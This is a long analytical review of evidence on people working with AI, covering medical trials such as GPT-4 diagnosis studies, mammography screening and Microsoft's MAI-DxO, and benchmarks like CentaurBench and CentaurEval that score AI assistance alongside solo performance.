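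Doctors and lawyers could keep improving on what AI does alone for longer than chess players did. A chess engine has complete information about the position, but an AI can miss what a doctor notices in the room. The goal in chess is also fixed, whereas a lawyer has to find out what the client wants. That may change during the case, and an AI can't work it out from the documents alone. This keeps a person involved, but perhaps only briefly each day. If a person's essential contribution is ten minutes spent explaining the goal, and the AI does everything else, an employer may still need far fewer people.

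Exact scoring helped chess engines improve, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. AI may improve more slowly at work that nobody can judge with certainty, because it has less to learn from. That uncertainty also makes it harder for people to know when to overrule the AI, so teams could have the potential to beat the AI alone for longer but be less likely to do so in practice.

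In work without a highest possible score, even a small human contribution can remain valuable after the AI has become much better than the person, because a slightly better drug or a cheaper bridge is still worth having. In chess, further improvement doesn't show in the result when games end in draws.

Other features would shorten the period. Correspondence chess players had days to study a move, but in work that requires decisions within seconds, such as blocking an attack on a computer network, the harm from waiting for a person may outweigh the benefit of their judgement. Frequent updates would also shorten the period, because they leave people less time to learn how their AI behaves than centaur players had with their engines.

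## Medicine: doctors, patients and models

A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may never find out, because patients recover by themselves or go elsewhere for care, whereas a chess player who wrongly overrules an engine usually suffers the consequences in the same game. Researchers often avoid this problem by testing doctors on old cases with known answers.

### Doctors with a language model

In early tests, a language model that was good at diagnosis gave little help to the doctors who used it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half also had GPT-4. Answers earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score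 was 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

That gives an uplift ratio (U) of 1.03 and a synergy ratio (S) of 0.83, a clear loss in use. Some of the loss probably came from elicitation, since the researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with a carefully written prompt, while the doctors had no training in prompting it.

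The same group did a second trial on decisions about treatment and care, where several answers can be defensible. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), which tested 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without. They also scored within a point of GPT-4 alone. The 95 percent interval for that difference ran from 9 points below the model to 7 above it, so the doctors may have relayed its answers, improved on them or made them worse.

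In the more recent ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 82 doctors at seven hospitals difficult cases from rheumatology, the branch of medicine that deals with joints and immune disease. One group then consulted Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system for diagnostic support, and the other used conventional search tools.

| Group | Correct before using the tool | Correct after | Time per case |
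|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional search | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The first row shows an 11-point improvement with the AI, and the second shows that doctors could get the same improvement without it. The AI replaced almost two minutes of searching, which a busy hospital might well want, but it didn't improve the diagnosis any more than searching did.

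The average gain across many such studies is small. Tretow, Ergon and colleagues (2026) pooled 42 studies of doctors with and without language models and found a Hedges' g of 0.22 for diagnostic accuracy, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with a model does better than about 59 percent of doctors without one. The gain varied widely by medical field and model, and most of the trials were reported in preprints or used simulated settings. The pooled figure measures only uplift, not synergy.

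### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of why a capable AI can help so little, because it varied both whether professional radiologists had an AI's predictions when reading chest X-rays and whether they had the patient's clinical history. The AI saw only the image and was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

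This setting looks well suited to complementarity because the patient's history contains information that the AI lacked. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions didn't on average, because they improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and neglected the correlation between the two.

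Agarwal and colleagues calculated that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who has the AI's prediction. This would be substitution within each case, although the hospital would still do better with both than with either alone. Someone would also have to decide in advance which cases go where, and the AI's confidence is one obvious guide.

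The experiment used an older kind of AI that gives only a probability. A radiologist couldn't ask it why it suspected pneumonia, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that can explain its answers.

### When the advice is wrong

Doctors who give an AI too little weight overall can still be misled by its mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (breast X-rays). Each image came with a suggestion that was presented as an AI's, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even they misclassified more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

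Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They gave half the doctors ChatGPT advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

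So doctors can underuse an AI's correct advice and still follow its incorrect advice. A test in which the AI is nearly always right shows little about whether doctors can tell good advice from bad.

Doctors who work with AI for a long time may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported signs of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of unaided examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could be responsible. But if the effect is real, it complicates every measure of uplift, because U rises when H falls. A trial run after several years of routine AI use could show a larger benefit than an earlier one only because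 the doctors in its control group had lost some of their skill.

### Patients asking for themselves

Members of the public know much less about medicine than doctors, so they should have more to gain from a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios in which someone falls ill, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

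| Condition | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the people with models at deciding what to do, and better at naming conditions, at about 47 percent. For naming conditions, U is therefore roughly 0.7 and S is below 0.4. None of the studies of doctors here found a loss in use this large.

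The conversations show why the models' ability didn't carry over to the people using them. People often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and people didn't reliably pick the right one to report.

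The high score for the models alone also depends partly on human work. The models received the whole scenario, and doctors had written it to include all the relevant facts. A person with a bad headache doesn't know that a stiff neck matters and may not mention it. If part of a doctor's skill is getting such facts out of people, the doctors who wrote the scenario had already done that part of the job for the models.

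Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. A developer who used them to save money on human participants would have missed most of the problem. Current models are much stronger than the three in the study and may be better at asking for missing information, so these scores are probably out of date.

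### Microsoft's comparison with doctors

A system that asks its own questions could avoid the first of these losses. Microsoft built one called MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only on request.

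Within MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles. It keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, chooses tests, argues against the leading theory, objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and checks the result for consistency. One case involved a patient who had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's model o3, given a simple prompt, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the five roles, the system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

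Across all the cases, o3 scored 78.6 percent with the simple prompt and 85.5 percent in the most accurate version of MAI-DxO. Weaker models gained more from MAI-DxO. A doctor who kept asking a plain chatbot "what else could it be?" might have elicited some of the same improvement.

The doctors did far worse. In the 2025 study, 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, got 19.9 percent right on the 56 most recent cases. But they worked without search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues had good reason to forbid these, because the published cases are online and a doctor could have looked up the answer. Still, this meant the study compared an AI trained on a vast amount of medical literature with people working from memory.

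The version published in *Science* in October 2026 partly corrects this, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83 percent. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) leads with the claim that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which is consistent with the score of doctors who had references. The system was almost four times as accurate as doctors without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors scored 47 percent.

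References therefore made a big difference, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap. The comparison was also unequal in other ways. It used individual doctors, whereas a generalist who suspected a rare cancer would normally send the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether to compare such a system with a single doctor or a whole hospital team, since nobody expects one doctor to master every field.

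Doctors working without AI are also becoming an unusual comparison group. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80 percent of the doctors who responded use AI at work. Much of that use is for paperwork, but nearly 40 percent use it to summarise research and standards of care. For a hospital deciding what to buy, the relevant control group is doctors with the tools they already have, including AI.

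The result supports replacing a lone generalist in one part of the job, which is deciding what to ask, which tests to order and what diagnosis the answers support, in hard cases on paper. The study didn't test doctors working with MAI-DxO, which is the condition that matters most for any broader conclusion. Those doctors might have scored lower than the system alone, just as doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone in 2024, or they might have caught some of the 17 percent of cases it got wrong.

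Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors reach independently. This will be a much more realistic test of H against A, but it won't measure HA.

### What a written case leaves out

In the Microsoft benchmark, MAI-DxO can ask for the result of a physical examination and the gatekeeper supplies it in clinical language. In a hospital, someone has to put a hand on the patient's abdomen and decide whether it is tender. So the score for the AI alone assumes a human examiner who does the work perfectly, and invisibly. (When a test isn't in the original case, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.)

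The benchmark also has no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. An AI could do very well on its diagnostic puzzles and still raise too many false alarms in ordinary practice, where many patients have only minor illnesses such as colds. Suppose 20 of 10,000 people who visit a clinic have a rare and serious disease, and an AI finds 83 percent of them, about 17. If it also wrongly diagnoses such a disease in 2 percent of everyone else, about 200 more people face needless tests and worry.

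Real records avoid the second of these problems. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess tested an OpenAI model on actual emergency patients at three points, from arrival to admission. The researchers hadn't tidied the records for the model. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for doctors. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, had not expected the model to work very well.

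But staff had written those records. A nurse had decided that the patient looked pale and that this was worth recording, and an experienced nurse will notice more. The AI's score therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever saw the patient. The study tests replacing the person who interprets the record, not the person who makes it. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the doctors in the study had the same records. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the researchers emphasised that their results don't suggest doctors can be removed from diagnosis.

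A correct diagnosis is also only a step towards a patient getting better. The patient must be able to afford the treatment and willing to take it, and many patients would recover anyway.

### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

One of the largest trials of a language model in everyday care took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most patients there without a doctor. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 of these officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to read what the officer typed during a visit, and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found.

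NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool worked as its designers hoped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because its rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The AI couldn't have heard the murmur, and Njeri says she would have sent the child home without the alert. This single case, which someone chose to report, shows complementarity in the strict sense.

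Over the whole trial, the effect on patients was too small to detect. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that hadn't gone away. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without. NPR nevertheless reports a 23 percent decrease, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and officers, and it can reverse the direction of the effect because the two groups weren't spread evenly across them. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of the others. If clinics like that had sicker patients, a benefit would not show in the raw figures. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with a useful reduction or a slight increase. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful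 difference would take about 139,000 people.

Judging from the records, a panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, with officers adding whatever would turn the signal green.

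The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the officers did about them.

| The panel's view of the AI's advice | Alerts | The officer's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate, definitely or mostly | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it in part | 573 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | Didn't follow it | 232 |

The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses came after advice that the panel thought sound. Officers fully followed only 195 alerts, so in most of these 634 cases they must have ignored good advice, in whole or in part. At most 42 of the unjustified responses can have come from following bad advice. Ignoring good advice is the opposite of the danger in the experiments with planted errors, and it is probably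 more common when the AI is usually right.

The trial had no AI-alone condition, so it can't show whether the clinics should have let the AI decide. Red alerts appear only when the AI flags a serious problem, so they are the visits where officers are most likely to have made a mistake. Officers may also have had good reasons for their decisions that were obvious from looking at the patient but never recorded in the notes. Researchers could easily add a partial AI-alone condition by having GPT-4o write its own diagnosis and plan from the same notes, then giving these to the panel along with the officers' versions, all unlabelled.

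GPT-4o got all its information about the patient from the officer, so it could contribute only medical knowledge and a second look. That may still be worth 4 cents a patient. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who wasn't involved in the trial, suggested to NPR that a better AI could draft the notes for the officer to edit, or talk to patients itself. Either change would shift more of the officer's work to the AI.

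### Mammography: one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial with about 106,000 women tested whether AI could identify which scans need both readers. The trial is the best example so far of substitution and complementarity in the same procedure.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked areas as suspicious on the scans that scored 10 and on others with fairly high scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

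For most women, then, the AI replaced the second radiologist, and one radiologist still read the scan. For the rest, two radiologists read the scan with the AI's help.

*Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports interim results for the first 80,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group did 46,345 readings, 44 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They also found more cancers, 244 against 203, or 5.3 per 1,000 readings with the AI and 2.4 without. The AI had mainly removed the readings least likely to find anything, so the remaining readings were more valuable on average. The same pattern appears in economists' task-based models of automation, with tasks in place of scans.

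Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading*. They counted both the cancers that radiologists found at screening and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
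| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The AI procedure did not cause more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but this could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers set out to show that the AI procedure was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they did. That is a strong result for a procedure that cuts the number of readings by nearly half, even if the 12 percent difference is due to chance.

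The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is harder to interpret. Radiologists with the AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra 76 must therefore be cancers that wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The share found at screening rises in either case. Results from the next round of screening would help distinguish the two, because if the AI found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find.

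We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from each of the AI's two roles. The marks may have led radiologists to tumours they would have missed, or knowing that a scan had scored 10 may have made them look harder at it. A third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's scores and marks, would separate the effect of guiding radiologists from the effect of replacing one. Comparing this group with the control group would show how much the guidance helped, and comparing it with the trial's AI group would show how many more cancers are missed without the second radiologist.

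## Benchmarks that score assistance as well as solo work

The full results of the Swedish mammography trial appeared more than two years after the interim ones. Developers choosing between versions of a model can't wait that long, so they rely on benchmarks, most of which test the model alone. Two position papers argue that benchmarks should also test people and AI working together. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls such tests centaur evaluations, and Kulveit and colleagues made a similar case a year later.

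### Do benchmarks steer AI towards replacing people?

Both papers make roughly the same argument. Benchmarks influence what developers build, and a benchmark that tests AI alone rewards systems that do a task in a person's place. Systems designed to help people would be better for workers and for society, so researchers should measure and reward that help.

Benchmarks plausibly influence developers, because a team with a score to raise will find ways to raise it, but they aren't the only influence. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026), who also want more collaborative AI, attribute the field's preference for automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. They also point to training data. Public code repositories record each step of how programmers built something, while law and medicine have no comparable public record, so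 models in those fields learn mostly from finished work. If customers pay more for a system that does the whole job, a new leaderboard may do little to change what companies sell.

The claim that solo benchmarks reward replacement matters only if doing a task and helping with it are different abilities. If the model that performs best alone were always the most helpful too, developers would choose the same model with either kind of benchmark. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a difference. Most solo tests give no credit for asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. In 2021, Bansal and others also found that maximizing an AI's solo accuracy can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict a complex model's mistakes.

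The argument is weakest in moving from helpful AI to better outcomes for workers. The customer-support assistant helped novices, which gave managers a reason not to pay for experts. Centaur evaluations also generate transcripts of people at work, which Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to publish. Unger and Narayanan observe that companies are already rushing to collect such records to automate more jobs. A benchmark meant to encourage assistance could therefore supply data for training AI to replace workers.

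### Counting minutes and tokens

Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose to score a team together with the resources it uses. On their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, they summarise each model i by a production function:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

The score is Y = fᵢ(L, K), where L is minutes of human time and K is the computing budget, which might be a number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Setting K to zero gives the score for people alone, and setting L to zero gives the score for the AI alone. Under the proposal, evaluators would also report how much the score rises with one more minute of human time (∂fᵢ/∂L) and with one more token (∂fᵢ/∂K).

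Here are invented scores for two models with the same computing budget:

| | No human time | 30 minutes of human time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 25 |
| Model P | 60 | 64 |
| Model Q | 45 | 72 |

P would beat Q on an ordinary benchmark but lose to it in a centaur evaluation. Half an hour of a person's time adds 25 points without AI, 4 points with P and 27 points with Q. So P mostly replaces the person, while Q makes the person's time slightly more valuable than it is without AI.

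The person's help can also be compared with extra computing bought for the same money. If the person earns $60 an hour, those 30 minutes cost $30. Suppose that with another $30 of computing, Q makes many attempts, picks the best and scores 71 by itself. The person then adds only one point more than the extra computing does, and a small fall in the price of tokens would remove that advantage. An evaluator who gave the model alone no more computing than the team used would report strong synergy and miss how easily spending more on computing could replace the person.

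The formula counts an expert's minute the same as a beginner's. Haupt and Brynjolfsson address this outside the formula, by requiring each evaluation to specify who takes part, what training they may have and what the interface lets them see.

### Three tiers of testing

Kulveit and colleagues describe three tiers of tests, only the last of which requires people. The cheapest tier is the ordinary solo benchmark, which screens for basic ability. The middle tier uses stand-ins for team tests, such as simulated users, which let designers try out many versions of a product. The most expensive tier uses real participants and is reserved for systems close to release and for fields where nobody has yet measured how well teams do.

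Kulveit and colleagues would start with programming, using real requests from open-source projects. They would compare four conditions: a person alone, the AI alone, a person and the AI working at the same time, and a person and the AI working at different times, such as when one drafts and the other edits later. Researchers would measure the number of issues resolved and the time taken. They would also record whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and test people on new problems without the AI before and after the session.

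That last test matters because people can do better with an AI without learning anything. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without. When everyone then played without help, the first group's advantage was only 0.25 discs, which could easily be chance. They still rated their own success higher, so a benchmark based on self-ratings would have recorded a benefit that was absent from their play.

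### Cost, noise and who takes part

Cost is an obvious objection to team tests, but they can be much cheaper than the $1.9 million biology trial described earlier. *CentaurEval* offered its 45 participants $40 each for four programming tasks, or $1,800 in total. Solo tests cost money too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, compared with $10 a task for the programmers, not counting the researchers' time for recruiting and supervising them. Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest keeping costs down with crowd workers, public competitions and tests within products that people already use.

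Crowd workers may use AI when they are supposed to work alone. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that AI-assisted submissions are uncommon but that researchers routinely approve them. A few would inflate the average human-alone score only slightly.

Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose teams using one model solve 31 percent of tasks and teams using another solve 36 percent. A study would need about 1,400 attempts with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, if every attempt came from a different person. Leaderboards for solo models routinely rank systems with smaller gaps. Kulveit and colleagues reply that having each person work under several conditions reduces the noise, and that some of the variation between people is worth measuring because a good assistant should adapt to its user. Both replies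 are fair, but a team benchmark will still be better at finding large differences than at ranking the top ten models.

Team scores also depend on who is recruited. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, less educated participants gained more from the same assistant than more educated ones, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations in both writing and content. A developer could make an assistant look more useful by recruiting people with less education. In a competition where developers choose their own users, a company could instead get a high team score by choosing very good ones. Randomly assigning people from the same pool to models would prevent both. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI the most important difference to control for, and think learning to measure it should come first.

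Solo scores matter for safety, but they can underestimate or overestimate what people could do with an AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues agree that solo scores matter, but add that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of people misusing it. However, novices using language models for biology often did worse than the models alone, so a solo test would overestimate what those novices could do. Evaluators need both solo and assisted scores because they can't tell beforehand which will be higher.

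### CentaurBench: the best worker may not be the best adviser

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) uses seven tasks based on real work to test whether a model that is good at a task is also good at helping with it. In automation mode, each model produces the finished work. In augmentation mode, it writes guidance for a weaker model, which then does the work. The weaker model is the same every time, so differences in the results come from the guidance. A panel of language models compares the results in pairs, with their sources hidden, using a rubric for each task. The researchers repeated everything ten times.

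The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks, the winner in automation mode did not win in augmentation mode. The correlation is better evidence that the rankings differ, because it uses all the models and not just the winners. The same model won in both modes on two tasks, which is more than chance would predict. If ten models competed and the two rankings were unrelated, the best solo model would be expected to win the assistance ranking on fewer than one of the seven tasks. Even if the best solo model were also the best adviser, random variation would cause it to lose on some tasks.

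More surprisingly, the guidance often did harm. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models, and only one model's guidance was better than none on average. *CentaurBench* cites a paper on the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty that informed people have in imagining what others don't know. Similarly, a strong model may recommend an approach that the weaker one can't carry out. The weaker model may also lose track of the task when given a long page of advice. Unlike the weaker model, an ordinary user could ask what the advice meant.

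Guidance can also contain the answer. If a strong model wrote the whole report and a weaker one copied it, the benchmark would give the strong model a high score for assistance even though it had done the work itself. If this were common, the two rankings would probably agree closely, and guidance from strong models would help nearly everywhere. Neither happened, so copying can't explain most of the results. It could still explain some of the cases where guidance helped, such as when the adviser worked out the key figure.

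To find out whether the weaker model contributed anything, the judges could grade the guidance as if it were the finished work. If it scored as well as the weaker model's final version, that would show the weaker model had added nothing. Another option is to restrict what an adviser may write. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of people writing essays with AI, gave its assistant separate rules for a "Teach-me" mode, which guides the writer, and a "Tell-me" mode, which generates text. A ban on answers would be hard to enforce, though, because a sufficiently detailed outline contains most of the content of an essay.

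Good guidance shows uplift for the weaker model, but it shows synergy only if the guided model also beats the adviser's own finished work. Otherwise, a user who cared only about quality would do at least as well giving the task to the adviser.

### When the worker is also a model

*CentaurBench* is cheap and easy to repeat because its worker is a model. The results apply directly to systems in which a strong model delegates to cheaper ones, but it is less clear that they apply to people.

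In Amin and colleagues' terms, information overlap between the two models is probably very high, because a stronger language model will have learned most of what a weaker one learned from its training text. A person can contribute things the adviser has never seen, such as what the client said on the phone, and the benchmark leaves out this kind of complementarity. It may also exaggerate the harm from bad advice. Kong and colleagues found that people gave an AI's information less than a third of the weight it deserved, whereas a model may follow its instructions faithfully. If so, bad guidance would harm people less than it harms the weaker model, and good guidance would also help them less.

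There is some evidence that the effect of help varies just as much with real people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people answered questions used to test AI safety. They were right 62.5 percent of the time without help, 61.7 percent when one method offered them candidate answers, and 64.5 percent when another split the questions into subtasks. The effects were much larger on some sets of questions. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one set, while the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on another.

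In the same study, the committees' accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from about 36 percent without its help to between 20 and 22 percent with it. Their accuracy rose on questions the model got right. People mostly reviewed the model's answers and seldom supplied missing ones, so their answers became more like the model's. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the conditions may account for part of this, but a lot of substitution can occur even when average accuracy barely changes.

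### CentaurEval: tasks chosen to need both

*CentaurEval* uses real people and reports the clearest synergy of any benchmark described here. Its designers wrote 45 templates for programming tasks and generated ten versions of each to test AI alone. Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of AI coding tools, each did four tasks, two by themselves and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

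| Condition | Tasks passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23 to 1.94% |
| AI alone, with a researcher fixing technical faults | 2.89% | 1.70 to 4.88% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1 to 28.2% |
| People with the AI | 31.11% | 22.5 to 41.3% |

In the second row, the researcher could install a missing program or fix a file permission but couldn't help with the reasoning. The AI in the table is Claude Sonnet 4, and none of the other four models did better alone.

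People passed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the AI, so U is 1.65. They gained most on the hardest third of the tasks, where passes rose from 2 in 30 to 7 in 30. S is also 1.65, because people working alone did much better than the AI alone.

But the AI scored near zero because the designers selected tasks it fails. They accepted a template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 1 of 20 versions and each of two other models solved at most 1 of 10. Because the AI's solo score is close to zero, any uplift counts as synergy. *CentaurEval* also includes tedious work and unfamiliar algorithms so that people will need the AI. The designers therefore made the tasks require both the person and the AI, and the experiment measured how large the benefit was. The results are evidence that such tasks exist and that people can benefit from AI on them, but not that such tasks are common.

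How the designers made the tasks hard for the AI also matters. One of the easy tasks is to count the numbers up to a given limit that read the same forwards and backwards in binary. The published summary states this well-defined exercise in a few lines, but participants and models received a longer version, in the designers' words "to make it hard for LLM parsing". So on some tasks the person's main contribution may have been to work out what the text meant and say it plainly. Working out what a client wants is a real skill in programming, but the test can't be used to distinguish it from elicitation unless the AI is also given the plain summary. If the AI solved the tasks from the summaries, we would know that people had helped by interpreting the text rather than by solving the problem.

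Just over half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another core algorithm.

The result may not hold for newer models. All five models date from July 2025 or earlier, and *CentaurEval* acknowledges that whether a task needs a person is "model-relative". Scale Labs now lists several models above 90 percent on the hard version of SWE-Bench Pro V2, which tests long software tasks in real projects. Those tasks are different, but models this capable could probably understand a short exercise despite a wordy description. If a new model solved more than 31 percent of *CentaurEval* on its own, S would fall below 1 unless the people using it also did better.

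The designers could replace each task that a new model solves with one it fails. The benchmark would then show complementarity every year, even if tasks that need a person were disappearing. They would learn more by drawing candidate tasks from ordinary work and reporting what share passed the entry test. If that share fell from half to one in a hundred, we would know that AI was taking over this work, whatever the team scored on the remaining tasks.

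### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other benchmarks measure how close AI is to replacing people by testing whether it can deliver finished work. *GDPval* compares a model's output with that of experienced professionals. By early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Newer models are stronger, so comparing them with experts may no longer reveal much.

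The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and video. Human graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's result in place of the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. That result is over a year old and may understate what today's agents can do. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists a best pass rate of 45.9 percent on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a different test made up of long professional tasks.

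AI could match experts on *GDPval* while failing almost every project in the Remote Labor Index because the two benchmarks set different tasks and grade them differently. *GDPval* gives the model a clear assignment and the files it needs, then has graders choose the better of two pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index requires a complete product of the kind a client pays for, often with several parts that have to fit together, so a video with one broken scene fails even if the rest is excellent.

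Parity on *GDPval* is good evidence that AI can produce a particular document in an expert's place, but not that the expert has nothing to add. If graders prefer the AI's work on half of the tasks and the expert's on the other half, someone who could always pick the better of the two would do better than either. Parity is therefore compatible with a large potential benefit from teamwork, but also with no benefit if the graders' preferences are mostly matters of taste.

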